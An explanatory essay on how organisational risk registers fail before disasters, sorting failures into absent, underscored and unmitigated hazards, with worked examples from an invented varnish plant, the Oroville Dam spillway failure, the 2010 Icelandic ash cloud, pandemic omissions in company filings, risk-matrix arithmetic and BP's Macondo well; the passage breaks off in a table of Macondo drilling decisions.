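# Absent, underscored or unmitigated: how risk registers failed before disasters, and which failures an audit of an AI developer can detect

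## How a risk register works and the three ways it can fail

A risk register is an organization's list of what could go wrong. Each row describes one risk, scores it, names a person responsible for it and records what that person will do about it. Companies, hospitals, engineering projects and governments keep them, in anything from a spreadsheet to dedicated software. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish documents that serve part of the same purpose for their models' severe risks.

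Organizations use a risk register mainly to decide where to direct money and attention. After a disaster it is also evidence, because its dated rows show what the organization had written down while it could still act. The register can have failed in three ways. It may have had no row for the hazard (the source of possible harm) that caused the disaster. It may have scored the hazard so low that nobody acted on it. Or it may have scored the hazard high while the planned safeguard was still waiting for a budget. An auditor who reads the register before a disaster is more likely to catch some of these failures than others, so it matters exactly where a register went wrong.

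### Filling in one row

The general standard for risk management is ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It describes a process in which an organization identifies risks, scores them through analysis and evaluation, treats them, and then monitors and reviews them, keeping a written record throughout.

Take an invented plant that makes varnish and employs forty people. A pump moves solvent from a storage tank to a mixing vessel, and the seal around the pump's shaft wears out with use. If the seal leaks, solvent can reach the hot motor and catch fire. The finished row might look like this:

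| Column | Entry for the pump fire |
|---|---|
| Risk | Fire at the solvent pump, spreading to the mixing hall |
| Cause | Worn shaft seal leaks solvent onto the hot motor |
| Likelihood | 3 out of 5 (about once in 50 years) |
| Severity | 4 out of 5 (a death, or loss of the building) |
| Score | 3 × 4 = 12 (the plant treats 12 or more as serious) |
| Owner | Maintenance manager |
| Measures | Vapour detector that stops the pump and shuts the valve; monthly test of the detector |
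| Residual risk | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Review date | Every March, and after any leak |

Someone first has to notice that the pump could catch fire. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of its risk vocabulary, defines identification as finding, recognizing and describing risks, and mentions historical data, theoretical analysis and expert opinion as ways of doing it. To do this at the varnish plant, the maintenance manager, an operator and an engineer spend an afternoon following the solvent from tank to vessel, asking at each fitting what could leak and what is hot nearby.

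The wording of the result matters. A textbook chapter, CAUL OER Collective's *Risk assessment process*, recommends that an entry give the source of uncertainty, the cause, the event, the consequences and the effect on the organization's objectives. The UK government's guidance for its own departments, *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, warns against entries that state only a consequence or just restate an objective in the negative. "Injury to staff" is an example of the first and "Failure to operate safely" of the second, and neither would lead anyone to inspect the seal.

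The team then scores the risk. The plant's maintenance log shows two seal leaks in ten years. Suppose the manufacturer reports that about one leak in ten ignites. The expected rate is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 fires a year, or one in fifty years. That is likelihood level 3 on a scale where level 3 runs from once in ten years to once in a hundred. For severity, *The Orange Book Management of Risk* tells departments to rate the worst credible case, so the team scores a burnt-out hall with someone inside it, even though a scorched pump is more likely. Multiplying likelihood level 3 by severity level 4 gives a rating of 12. Many organizations read the rating off a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, but the arithmetic behind these grids has defects.

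A score is useful only when compared with the risk the organization is prepared to accept. At 12, the plant has to act. Following the options in the UK guidance, the owners could avoid the risk by giving up solvent-based varnish, make a fire less likely or less damaging, share the cost with an insurer, or keep the risk "by informed decision". They choose the detector. If it fails to respond one time in fifty, the expected rate drops from 0.02 fires a year to 0.0004, or once in 2,500 years, which is likelihood level 1. Severity stays at 4 because the detector does nothing about a fire that has already started. The residual risk score is therefore 4, but only *if the detector works as described*. ISO 31000 notes in its definition of a control that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume.

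Whether anyone acts on the risk also depends on the owner and treatment plan listed in the row. ISO's vocabulary defines a risk owner as someone with the accountability and authority to manage the risk, so a maintenance manager who cannot approve buying a detector is an owner in name only. Under the UK guidance, a treatment plan should include the resources it needs and its expected start and finish dates, both of which are missing from "Consider vapour detection". The row has a review date because the other columns can become outdated. For example, if the plant changes to a more volatile solvent in June, a likelihood estimated in March no longer applies.

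### Breaking the row

Now suppose a contractor installed the pump in April, a month after the yearly review, and nobody reopened the register. It lists forklift collisions, slips and chemical burns, but not a pump fire. The pump burns in November. This is an absent hazard, meaning that no entry covered the hazard that caused the disaster. According to the textbook chapter, people can't act on a risk that nobody has identified.

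Most registers contain an entry broad enough to seem to cover almost any hazard. A workable test of whether an entry covered a hazard is whether carrying it out in full would have brought someone to the source of the danger. If the varnish plant's register had a row for "fire" and its measure was extinguishers in the offices, completing that work would not have brought anyone to the pump, so the pump hazard would count as absent despite the heading. A hazard can be absent from the register even when people on the site knew about it, as the mechanic who wiped up the leaks did.

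In another version, the register lists the fire, but the team gave it a likelihood of 1 because the plant had never had one. The score came to 4, below the plant's cutoff, so no one bought a detector. Yet the two leaks were already in the maintenance log, and the manufacturer's figure was in the manual. This hazard is underscored, meaning the organization listed it with a lower likelihood or severity than the evidence available at the time supported.

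The fire alone does not prove that the score was too low, because unlikely events happen routinely over enough rows and years. A pump with a true fire risk of 1% a year has about a 26% chance of burning at least once in thirty years. If a register has a hundred independent rows, each correctly scored at 1% a year, at least one of those events will happen in about 63% of years. Calling each of them an underscored hazard would fault a register whose scores were correct. If the log had shown no leaks and the manufacturer's records had put fires at one in several thousand pump-years, the score of 1 would have been fair and the plant would have been unlucky.

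A claim that a risk was underscored has to rest on documents written before the disaster. The textbook chapter lists hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that what happened was inevitable, among common errors of judgement, and accident inquiries are obviously prone to it. "Available" evidence should mean evidence that the organization held or could have obtained with ordinary effort, such as its own logs, suppliers' notices and published reports on similar accidents. The limit of ordinary effort is arguable, but it certainly excludes a test that nobody had yet invented.

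In the last version, the team scores the hazard 12 and lists the detector in the measures column. But the purchase never gets a budget, or delivery is not due until December, or the detector keeps raising false alarms until an operator switches it off. A hazard is unmitigated when the organization lists it and rates it serious, but the measures are missing, unfunded, late or ineffective.

The switched-off detector is the worst of these variants because the register still shows the risk as reduced. At the varnish plant, it would list the pump's residual risk as 4 when the actual risk was 12. The textbook chapter works through the same situation with a worker who makes a mistake once in 1,000 activities and a warning system that fails once in 1,000 times. With both working, one error in 1,000,000 activities should get through. With the warning system off, one in 1,000 does, so managers who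 assume both are working underestimate the error rate by a factor of a thousand. The chapter adds that a worker who relies on the warning may be less careful than before, which would raise the error rate further.

A measure should count as ineffective only if it worked less well than it was rated in the register entry. If a detector responds to 49 fires out of 50 and the entry allowed for that failure rate, a fire it misses is part of the risk the plant accepted. A serious risk that the directors knowingly accepted without any measures is harder to classify. It still counts as unmitigated, whether or not they had good reasons, because the hazard was listed and rated serious but nothing was done to reduce it.

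### Assigning a type

To sort a real disaster, take the questions in the order in which people fill in the row:

1. Was there an entry, written before the event, that covered it? If not, the hazard was absent.
2. Was the entry's score defensible on the evidence then available? If not, the hazard was underscored.
3. If the score was serious, were the measures in place and working? If not, the hazard was unmitigated.

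A disaster can occur even when the register has not failed in any of these three ways. Either the risk was correctly scored as low, or the measures worked as well as claimed and the residual risk led to the disaster. An investigator who attributes such a disaster to one of the three failures is misclassifying it.

The order matters because an early failure usually leads to the later ones. A hazard with no row has no score or measures, and a hazard with a score of 4 rarely gets a budget. Stopping at the first "no" identifies the earliest failure, but it makes unmitigated hazards look rarer than they are, and some disasters deserve more than one label. The scheme is also harder to apply when a register keeps only one score, net of measures. A low score may then mean that the assessors misread the evidence about the hazard or that they trusted a safeguard that wasn't working, and an auditor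 needs the working papers to tell which.

West's *Predicting the unpredictable* summarizes an article by the management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman, in which leaders need recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation to avoid foreseeable disasters. These correspond closely to listing a hazard, scoring it and acting on it. Their scheme is about leaders and organizations, though, and Bazerman has described how hard it is to apply from the inside. In Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), he recalls a court case in which he was slow to see that pressure on him to change his testimony might be witness tampering. He asks, "did I not notice or did I notice and not act?" and says the truth is often somewhere in between. Outsiders can use a dated register to check whether a hazard had been listed by that date, although the register can't establish what anyone had noticed.

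### Which documents count, and why they disagree

Hazard logs, safety cases and national risk assessments count as risk registers here, alongside the corporate kind, because they serve the same purpose. A hazard log is a running list of hazards that engineers keep while they design or operate a system such as railway signalling. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough to run. Operators in some industries must give one to a regulator, and the argument must start from a list of hazards. A national risk assessment covers a whole country. In the UK's National Security Risk Assessment, government planners score the reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, which is a severe but plausible version of the event.

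An engineer's worried email can be very good evidence of what a risk's score should have been, but it is not a register, because nobody had to rate the risk or assign it an owner.

One company may hold several risk registers at once. According to *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, risk processes will differ between levels of an organization and need only be aligned. In cybersecurity, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) explains the value of "rolling up" risk measures from single systems to the whole enterprise. A companion volume from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how separate cybersecurity registers feed into an enterprise register.

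Information gets lost as risks are reported up an organization. Suppose the varnish plant belongs to a group with forty sites, which measures severity by financial loss and reserves level 4 for losses above $100 million. A fire that costs $3 million is a 1 on that scale, so the group scores it 3 while the plant scores it 12. Neither score is a mistake, because ISO's vocabulary bases the criteria for judging risk on an organization's objectives, and the group's objectives differ from the plant's. Other differences are errors, as when the group's copy is a year old and still shows a detector that the plant has since switched off. A failure type therefore describes how a particular register treats a hazard. If the plant listed the pump at 12 and asked for money, but the group's directors had no entry for it, the hazard was unmitigated in the plant's register and absent from the directors'.

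### Who checks a register

An audit is an examination of records, systems and practices against stated criteria, by people independent of those who produced them. Internal auditors work for the organization but outside the departments they examine. The UK guidance places them in a third line, behind the managers who own the risks and the specialists who monitor those managers. External auditors work outside the organization and often have a narrower task. For example, the National Audit Office, which audits UK government departments, has a statutory duty to certify their financial statements and also studies value for money. Regulatory inspectors act for the state and check compliance with the law. Unlike hired auditors, they often have the power to enter a site and order changes.

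ISO 31000 can supply the criteria for an internal or external audit, but organisations cannot be certified to it, because ISO's *Risk management* (2018) contains guidance rather than requirements. An auditor can compare the varnish plant's practice with the guidance and record the differences. Whether the auditor finds the pump depends a good deal on who the auditor is. The textbook chapter cites a New Zealand prosecution, *WorkSafe NZ v Precision Animal Supplements Ltd*, in which consultants had audited the company's site in February 2017 and made recommendations. The judge remarked that the health and safety consultant had no experience in managing health risks or hazardous substances.

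## Hazards that were never listed

When people decide what a hazard list will cover, they exclude some hazards before anyone has thought about them. If the safety team at the varnish plant sets out to review only the mixing hall, it won't look for hazards in the tank yard. Esso never carried out the hazard study it had planned for its oldest gas plant at Longford, Australia, and in 1998 that plant exploded. A review can also be limited to certain consequences. A team looking for events that could kill someone may pass over one that would close the site for a year without killing anyone.

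Hazards also go unlisted when a team short of time copies last year's register and changes the date. Any hazard missed once stays missing, and after a few rounds the list looks as if several teams had checked it. A team can't list hazards its members don't know about, either. At the varnish plant, the manager, the operator and the engineer spend their afternoon tracing the solvent without the mechanic who wipes up the leaks. And if a contractor maintains the pump but the plant owns the hall, each may assume the other has listed the risk of fire.

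In all these cases somebody could have named the hazard, whereas even the best team could not have listed one unknown to everyone, such as a chemical reaction that no laboratory has yet observed. The usual way to tell the two kinds apart is to look for a document from before the disaster that describes the danger. Such documents exist for both disasters below, so people outside the team that wrote the list knew about each hazard. We can infer little from this about how common unknown hazards are, because they leave no early document to find.

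### Three reviews of Oroville Dam

Oroville Dam in northern California is the tallest dam in the United States. The California Department of Water Resources owns it, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydropower dams, oversees its safety together with a state regulator. Floodwater can leave the lake by two spillways. The main spillway has gates at the top and a long concrete chute down to the Feather River. The emergency spillway beside it is a concrete weir without gates or a chute. If the lake rises above the weir, water pours over it and runs down a natural hillside, which had never happened before February 2017.

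FERC required the department to do a potential failure mode analysis alongside its five-yearly safety inspections. A team gathers the records, inspects the site, brainstorms ways the dam could fail and sorts them into four categories, the last of which means "ruled out". The result works as a risk register, with hazards, ratings and follow-up actions. The Independent Forensic Team (2018), which investigated the spillway failure, reviewed all three analyses.

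| Review | Effort | What the team listed | Failure of the main chute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | One day, 33 people | 1 failure mode and 4 further candidates | No entry |
| 2009 | One day, 18 people | 1 more failure mode | No entry |
| 2014 | About two weeks, 33 people | 20 failure modes and 31 further candidates | Listed as a candidate, then ruled out |

The one failure mode from 2004 concerned water leaking through broken instrument tubes into the core of the dam, and the one added in 2009 concerned a tunnel outlet. The teams ruled out both. In 2004 the participants remarked that it was "surprising to see the hundreds of shears" (bands of crushed rock) on a foundation map. But the map showed the main dam, and apparently nobody asked whether the rock under the spillways was as good as they all assumed.

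The 2014 team did list a failure of the chute. Its candidate F5 began with the concrete lining breaking up, either because water pressure lifted the slabs or because collapsing vapour bubbles damaged them. The rock underneath would then erode until the gate structure at the top collapsed. The team put this in the ruled-out category, recording that the concrete was in good condition, that the rock was "very competent" and that large flows wouldn't last long enough to cause significant erosion.

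### What the older records held

Geologists exploring the site in 1948 and 1961 found very weathered rock extending tens of feet down. In a 1962 report they warned that it would erode faster than sound rock and that "where this is critical, the rock should be protected."

A second panel reviewed the failure for FERC. *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations to Improve Effectiveness* (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018) describes how builders excavating for the chute in 1966 crossed a 75-foot-wide zone of highly weathered, sheared rock. State inspectors judged the ground there the softest along the chute, yet the contractor dug only one or two feet below the planned level before laying the slab on clay. The 1970 geological map of the finished foundations marks the zone, with weathered rock to a depth of 60 to 75 feet. The slab failed at that spot in 2017.

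The concrete also showed warning signs. The builders had laid drainpipes that stuck up into the underside of the slab, thinning it from 15 inches to 7 or less above the pipes, and it cracked along them within a month of being poured. During the first large release of water, in 1969, so much came out of the drains that observers called the flows "mystifying". Inspectors reported the cracks and drain flows for decades with little or no concern. The department repaired the chute in 1977, 1985, 1997, 2009 and 2013, often patching earlier patches.

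The hazard was well documented, but no single document described it in full. To see the whole hazard, a reader had to compare the map of the soft ground with the drawings of the thin slab and the repair history, and the Independent Forensic Team found no record that anyone had done so. Hendron and colleagues concede that the drain flows alone would have been hard to connect with a coming slab failure. The chute had also carried far larger flows in earlier floods, including 160,000 cubic feet per second in 1997, which gave the reviewers some reason for confidence.

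### How the information stayed out of the reviews

Much of the error came from copying earlier reports. The final geology report left out the detailed borehole logs of the 1960s, and its opening description correctly said that the local rock, amphibolite, is hard and dense where unweathered. Much of the rock was weathered, but later reports dropped the qualification. By the eighth five-yearly inspection, in 2010, consultants were writing that "the amphibolite bedrock has been described as sound, hard rock." The same consultants looked at the hillside below the emergency spillway from a deck above the gates and estimated that one to four feet of soil covered the bedrock. Their successors in 2014 repeated this estimate almost word for word.

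In the early to mid-2000s, when the dam's licence was up for renewal, outside groups that had gone back to the original records questioned whether the hillside would withstand a spill. FERC asked the department to investigate. After a very brief review, a department geologist answered in a 2005 memo that the emergency spillway stood on "bedrock that will not erode." The borehole logs attached to the memo showed deep weathering, but as far as the forensic team could establish, FERC did not notice the contradiction. In 2009, department staff estimated how much material a spill would wash away and assumed a depth of three to four feet, although a table in their own report listed weathered rock down to 36.5 feet.

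The geologist who wrote the 2005 memo represented the department at all three failure mode reviews. He was experienced and widely respected, and interviewees told the forensic team that his opinions on the rock were "more than strong". The department also supplied ten of the twenty core members in 2014. Its staff trusted the outside consultants, who relied on the staff for the geology. The team's structural engineers spent plenty of time on the gates and their anchorages, but apparently nobody on the team specialized in structures that carry fast-moving water. Such specialists knew about slab uplift by then. Engineers' understanding of how spillways fail had improved a lot since the 1960s, but none of the five-yearly inspectors mentioned it.

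In 2014 the team had access to evidence of the hazard. More than 300 documents were available to it. The references it listed did not include the detailed borehole logs, but participants remembered studying the foundation maps closely, and those maps clearly show weathered rock at the failure site. Evidently, someone who already believed the rock was sound could look at the maps without changing their mind.

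The scope of the reviews mattered as much as the geology. FERC's process concentrated on the uncontrolled release of a reservoir, and staff at both regulators told the forensic team that engineers treat spillways as the "little brother" of dams. According to participants, the 2014 team asked whether erosion would reach the gates and empty the lake if the slab failed, but never examined in detail whether the slab could fail. It concluded that erosion would not reach that far, and the forensic team thought this may well have been correct. But the question did not cover the other ways a broken spillway could harm people downstream.

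The work was also split between offices. The department's chief dam safety engineer sat in the operations division with no reporting tie to the engineering division, and Hendron and colleagues concluded that he had little influence beyond inspections and surveillance. The department classed the chute repairs as routine maintenance so, as was normal practice in the United States, it did not submit the 2009 and 2013 repairs to the regulators for approval. The department used to publish its own performance reports on the dam, and the later ones correctly repeated that the depth of weathering was "substantial". It stopped after a 2006 draft because the federally required inspections were supposed to cover the same information, but those inspectors never covered the bedrock in detail.

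### The failure, and which label fits

On 7 February 2017, with the main spillway running, water got under the chute through cracks and joints and lifted a section of the slab. (Hendron and colleagues think the slab may first have sagged into a void that decades of seepage had washed out beneath it.) The flow tore away more slabs and eroded the rock. Operators closed the gates to inspect the damage, and the lake rose.

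Managers could send water down the broken chute or let the lake spill over the emergency weir. Geologists and dam safety engineers wanted to use the chute as much as was safe. Department executives and operations staff were more worried about debris in the river, which was backing water up towards the powerplant, so they limited the chute's flow. On 11 February the lake went over the weir for the first time, by 1.6 feet at most. The 2009 reviewers had put the emergency spillway's capacity at 445,000 cubic feet per second. The flow that February peaked at 12,500, but by the next day it had eroded the hillside back towards the weir. About 180,000 people had to evacuate, though the weir held.

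The chute failure was absent from the 2004 and 2009 reviews. Hendron and colleagues write as though the 2009 team had considered and dismissed it, but the forensic team, whose account is more detailed and summarizes each review separately, found no such entry. The 2014 team listed a failure starting with the loss of the lining, but called it highly unlikely on grounds that the maps, drawings and repair history contradicted. By 2014 the hazard was therefore underscored rather than absent, because following up that entry would have led someone to examine the slab and the clay under it.

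The sequence that forced the towns downstream to evacuate is harder to label, because the 2014 team listed each of its parts with too low a rating and did not list the link between them. In one candidate failure mode, water eroded the hillside below the emergency spillway, but this assumed the largest flood considered possible, with more than ten feet of water over the weir, and erosion starting at the river about three-quarters of a mile away. In other candidates, a power cut or a jammed gate sent water over the weir in a smaller flood. The team dropped these because the emergency spillway would then be "functioning as designed". No candidate had damage to the chute forcing operators to rely on the hillside.

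A better-resourced organization might also have missed the link between the two spillway failures. Two months after the failure, the US Army Corps of Engineers asked whether its own method would have caught it. It concluded that its assessors would probably have identified both spillway failures and rated the risk small, but were unlikely to have connected them. Its analysts usually stop following a chain of events once they decide it will not release the reservoir.

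After the failure, Hendron and colleagues urged FERC to set up a standing board of specialists to re-examine a few completed dam reviews each year. They also wanted owners to submit all repairs for review before starting them, whatever the owners called the work. The California Department of Water Resources received a new risk analysis of Oroville Dam from independent consultants in 2020, according to its *Oroville Level 2 Risk Analysis Public Summary*.

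### The ash cloud of April 2010

The 2004 and 2009 reviews of Oroville Dam omitted its hazard, and in 2010 one country's published list of hazards omitted volcanic ash. After 18 years of intermittent unrest, the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted explosively from 14 April to 22 May that year. Westerly and northerly winds carried the ash towards mainland Europe, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and air travel across the continent stopped for days.

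The British government first published a National Risk Register in 2008 and followed it with the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register for Civil Emergencies* (2010). Volcanic eruptions were added in the next edition, the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2012). The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Main Changes to the National Risk Register* (2012) lists two kinds of eruption among the additions, one rich in ash and the other rich in gas. The Associated Press' *Solar storms join floods, terrorism as risks to UK* (2012) also describes volcanic eruptions as new since the 2010 edition. The public register therefore did not include volcanic ash when ash closed the airspace, and did not add it until about two years later.

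The label applies only to the public register, which is the published version of a classified National Risk Assessment. The 2012 edition draws on the 2011 assessment, so government planners had presumably assessed ash by then. They may have considered it before the eruption and left it out of the published version, which would be a different type of failure. The public editions don't show whether this happened.

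According to a report on the eruption published on PreventionWeb, the United Nations' website on disaster risk, specialists had recognized the growing problem of aircraft flying into volcanic ash for nearly 30 years. The aviation industry also understood, well before 2010, that Icelandic volcanoes could disrupt flights over Britain and the North Atlantic. The report's first recommendation was to add ash to the National Risk Register. The most likely reason nobody had done so earlier seems to be that no single body was responsible for the risk. The volcano was in Iceland, the airlines treated ash as a matter of flight safety, and the register covered emergencies in Britain. This is an inference that the documents do not confirm.

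The published register had omitted volcanic gas as well as ash. In 1783 and 1784, Iceland's Laki eruption spread noxious gas across Europe as smog, causing crop failures, famine and thousands of deaths. Planners added this kind of eruption to the register only after a much less deadly one had stranded a great many travellers. By 2012 the government was calling a repeat of Laki "one of the highest-priority risks" facing Britain.

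An entry written before 2010 could have looked much like the one planners use now. The Cabinet Office's *Volcanic eruption*, a later entry in the register, describes a three-month eruption that severely disrupts UK airspace for up to 15 days and moderately disrupts it for another 10. It names Iceland as the greatest source of risk and allows for British nationals being stranded abroad.

### How much a list can miss

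One list on its own gives no idea of how much is missing from it. Two lists of the same thing at least allow a comparison, and Oroville supplies a rough one. In 2004, 33 people working for one day produced five possible failures, counting the candidates they rejected. In 2014 a team of the same size produced 51 in about two weeks. If the later list were complete, the earlier one would have held about a tenth of it. The ratio is loose, because the 2014 team may have divided the failures more finely, and its own list was evidently incomplete. (Overlap between two independently made lists can support an estimate of what both missed, but the 2014 team was not independent of the earlier reviews. The department's geologist took part in all of them.)

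Hendron and colleagues also looked at other dams under the same inspection regime as Oroville. They judged that all or most of several recent dam safety incidents could be traced to design or operating deficiencies that the five-yearly reviews had not detected. At Wanapum Dam in Washington state, reviewers had apparently also accepted earlier summaries without going back to the original calculations. Hendron and colleagues don't report how many reviews missed something that later failed, or how many reviews of sound dams missed nothing important, so their judgement can't be turned into a rate.

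The omission of pandemics can be counted across thousands of companies. Public companies in the United States, except smaller ones, must include a section on the risks they face in their annual reports to the securities regulator. Of the 2,427 reports filed in 2018 with such a section, excluding those from health care and drug companies, which routinely mention disease, only 509 (just under 21%) used any of 18 terms such as "pandemic", "epidemic", "SARS" or "infectious disease". The word "pandemic" appeared in 12.6%. The World Health Organization had been warning of the danger for years, and an influenza pandemic had killed about 12,500 Americans in 2009 and 2010.

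A word search is a crude test because it misses a company that wrote about "a public health emergency" and counts one that only included "epidemics" in a long list of misfortunes. Probably well under 21% of the companies would pass the test used for the varnish plant, which was whether acting on the entry would have led anyone to the danger. One insurer wrote a two-paragraph subsection on pandemics and other disasters, with no specifics beyond acknowledging that one might happen.

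How often an industry's companies mentioned disease showed little relation to how much the industry suffered from it. Three-quarters of restaurant and hotel companies used one of the terms. Fewer than 6% of oil companies did, and oil shares lost nearly 60% of their value between 3 February and 23 March 2020, though a price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia accounts for some of that. If the most exposed industries had warned most often, the share of companies giving a warning would have a strong negative correlation with stock returns in those weeks. The correlation was 0.137, which across forty-odd industries is hard to distinguish from no relationship. Past experience seems to have mattered more, as the four companies that used the terms most often all did most of their business in Asia, where SARS had spread in 2003.

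## Hazards listed with too low a score

Organizations use scores to decide which of the hazards on a register get money and attention. The 2014 team at Oroville Dam listed the loss of the spillway's concrete lining, but rated it so low that nobody followed it up, because the team had misjudged the rock. Even people who judge a hazard correctly can give it a misleading score, because they lose information when they put their estimates into a risk matrix.

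### What a matrix does to the numbers

Imagine a 5 by 5 matrix on which each level stands for ten times as much as the one below.

| Level | Likelihood in a year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 death |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10 deaths |
| 3 | 1% | 100 deaths |
| 4 | 10% | 1,000 deaths |
| 5 | 100% | 10,000 deaths |

Wide steps are common because one register may have to include both minor accidents and national disasters. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, has used likelihood levels that each cover a range five times higher than the last.

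Suppose a chemical works scores each hazard by multiplying its likelihood rating by its severity rating. A toxic gas release rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity scores 5, and a warehouse fire rated 2 and 3 scores 6. If the gas release has a 0.0001 chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000 people, its expected deaths, or long-run average, are 1 a year. If the fire has a 0.001 chance and would kill 100, its expected deaths are 0.1 a year. Managers who work down the list by score will deal with the fire first, although the gas release has ten times the expected deaths.

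The matrix misranks hazards because it multiplies levels that already stand for powers of ten. With likelihood level L and severity level S, the expected deaths per year are 10^(L−5) × 10^(S−1), or 10^(L+S−6). Adding the levels would therefore rank the cells correctly. The five cells whose levels add up to 6 all have one expected death a year, but their scores are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Multiplying gives hazards at both ends of the grid, including rare catastrophes, lower scores than equally deadly hazards in the middle.

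A cutoff makes this worse. If the chemical works adopts the varnish plant's rule that a score of 12 or more is serious, no hazard at likelihood 1 or 2 can qualify, because the highest possible score at likelihood 2 is 10. The works would then not need to act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000 people.

Adding the levels would fix the order of the cells, but it wouldn't recover the information the team lost by choosing a level. Suppose likelihood 2 covers annual chances from 0.1% up to 1%, and severity 3 covers 100 deaths up to 1,000. A hazard with a 0.9% chance of killing 900 people then has 8.1 expected deaths a year. A hazard with a 1% chance of killing 100 people has one, yet it sits a level higher on likelihood and at the same level on severity, which no formula applied to the levels can correct.

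In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these defects mathematically. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many of the other pairs tie or fall in cells that leave their order open, rather than being ranked wrongly. He also showed that when more severe events tend to be less likely, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

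The blog Eight to Late (2009), which goes through Cox's proof, calls it seriously counter-intuitive that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. A matrix can even do worse than chance. If a scaffold collapse with likelihood 3 and severity 2 is added to the chemical works' list as a third hazard, it scores 6 and has 0.1 expected deaths a year, the same as the fire. The gas release is the largest of the three risks but has the lowest score, so anyone who uses the scores to compare it with either of the others will choose wrongly, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Most registers tend toward this pattern, since small accidents are usually common and huge ones rare.

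Cox's last objection is that nobody can objectively assign a severity level to an event whose consequences are uncertain, and two people may give the same risk opposite ratings. Their ratings depend heavily on which version of the event they picture, as UK planners found after scoring a new infectious disease far below pandemic influenza. Cox recommends using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them.

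Even critics of risk matrices can see their appeal. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) mentions their simplicity, their traffic-light colours and that a team can fill one in with little or no data. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends them, says they work well for getting timely results from a facilitated workshop and for presenting data. He accepts that they can mislead when used by people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. Replying to Cox, he adds that the only severity table in Cox's paper is a poor example and that it lacks proper descriptions of likelihood.

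Talbot is right that clearer definitions would reduce disagreement between users, but they wouldn't fix the arithmetic. Every level in the chemical works' matrix had an exact number, and the gas release still ranked last. His better argument is that a matrix is useful if it gets an operator and an engineer arguing about a pump, whatever score they end up with. That holds as long as people go on to discuss the hazard itself and don't simply go by the score.

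Oil companies often did base decisions on the risk score. A review in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* examined 30 papers, published from 2000 onwards, that promoted risk matrices as a best practice and showed one in use. BP used a risk matrix to plan the Macondo well.

### Macondo: a safety risk priced as a cost

On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas rose through the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig above it. Eleven men died, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton pumped the cement that should have sealed the bottom of the well. Drillers call an unplanned flow of oil or gas into a well a kick, and a kick they fail to control becomes a blowout. Well control is the work of preventing both.

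The US offshore regulator's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, 2011) describes how BP managed the well's risks. A company standard issued in January 2009 required every facility to keep a risk register with an action plan, and to look for dangers its workers had grown used to. BP also recommended a web-based tool for drilling risks, but the Macondo engineers used a spreadsheet, and listed 23 risks in it while planning the well.

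The spreadsheet offered eight categories of impact: health and safety, environmental, reputation, cost, schedule, production, reserves and net present value. The team divided all 23 risks among cost, production and schedule, and put a well control problem under cost.

Part of the reason was the process the team was following. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), BP had developed this commercial process in 2001 to make drilling more efficient. It defined risks as uncertain events that could affect "the delivery of well objectives". BP was replacing this process with one that concentrated on health, safety and the environment, but didn't plan for its Gulf of Mexico unit to comply until June 2010.

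The team's choice of category also determined the scale on which it measured severity. On the cost scale it rated the well control problem "medium", meaning a loss of $1 million to $3 million. The rig cost BP about $533,000 a day, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), so the estimate equals roughly two to six days of rig time. That is a believable cost for a stuck pipe, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the team was probably picturing a problem of that kind, in which it would have to abandon the hole and drill again. A blowout should be rated by its effect on people, as BP's Gulf unit had done in January 2010, when it rated loss of well control at a level that meant three or more could die and ranked it among its two highest major accident risks.

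The rating also determined how BP would handle the risk. BP's rules required reducing a middle-band risk only "where cost beneficial", and the team accepted the risk and proposed no further action. That choice would have been much harder to justify if the team had recorded several possible deaths.

Evidence for a higher score predated the January 2010 ranking and was already in BP's files when the Macondo engineers filled in their spreadsheet. In June 2008, BP issued a procedure for studying major accidents that named blowouts among the offshore scenarios. An internal review the same year found that engineers and operating staff did not fully understand the major hazards they worked with.

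The blowout is better classed as underscored than absent, because the entry covered the hazard but the team measured it on the wrong scale. Anyone who had properly followed up a well control problem in 2009 would have had to ask what stood between the reservoir and the rig. There is still a case for calling the blowout absent, since the engineers never scored it if they were thinking only of a stuck pipe.

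### Risks that appeared after the scoring stopped

BOEMRE found that the team did no risk analysis in the register after 20 June 2009, exactly ten months before the blowout. (The U.S. Chemical Safety Board seems to date the finished register to January 2010. Either way, the team had stopped before it made the decisions that mattered most.)

Before a well could pass from planning to drilling in BP's five-stage process, an outside team of specialists had to review its design and risks. Once drilling began, there was no such review, and the team leader largely decided whether to do any formal risk analysis. Yet almost every decision that the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill identified as a possible contributor to the blowout came during drilling. Four of these decisions are examples of what the register missed.

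| Decision in April 2010 | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| Use 6 centralizers rather than 21 | These devices hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole, so that cement can flow evenly around it |
| Skip the cement evaluation log | The log would have helped show whether the cement had sealed the well |
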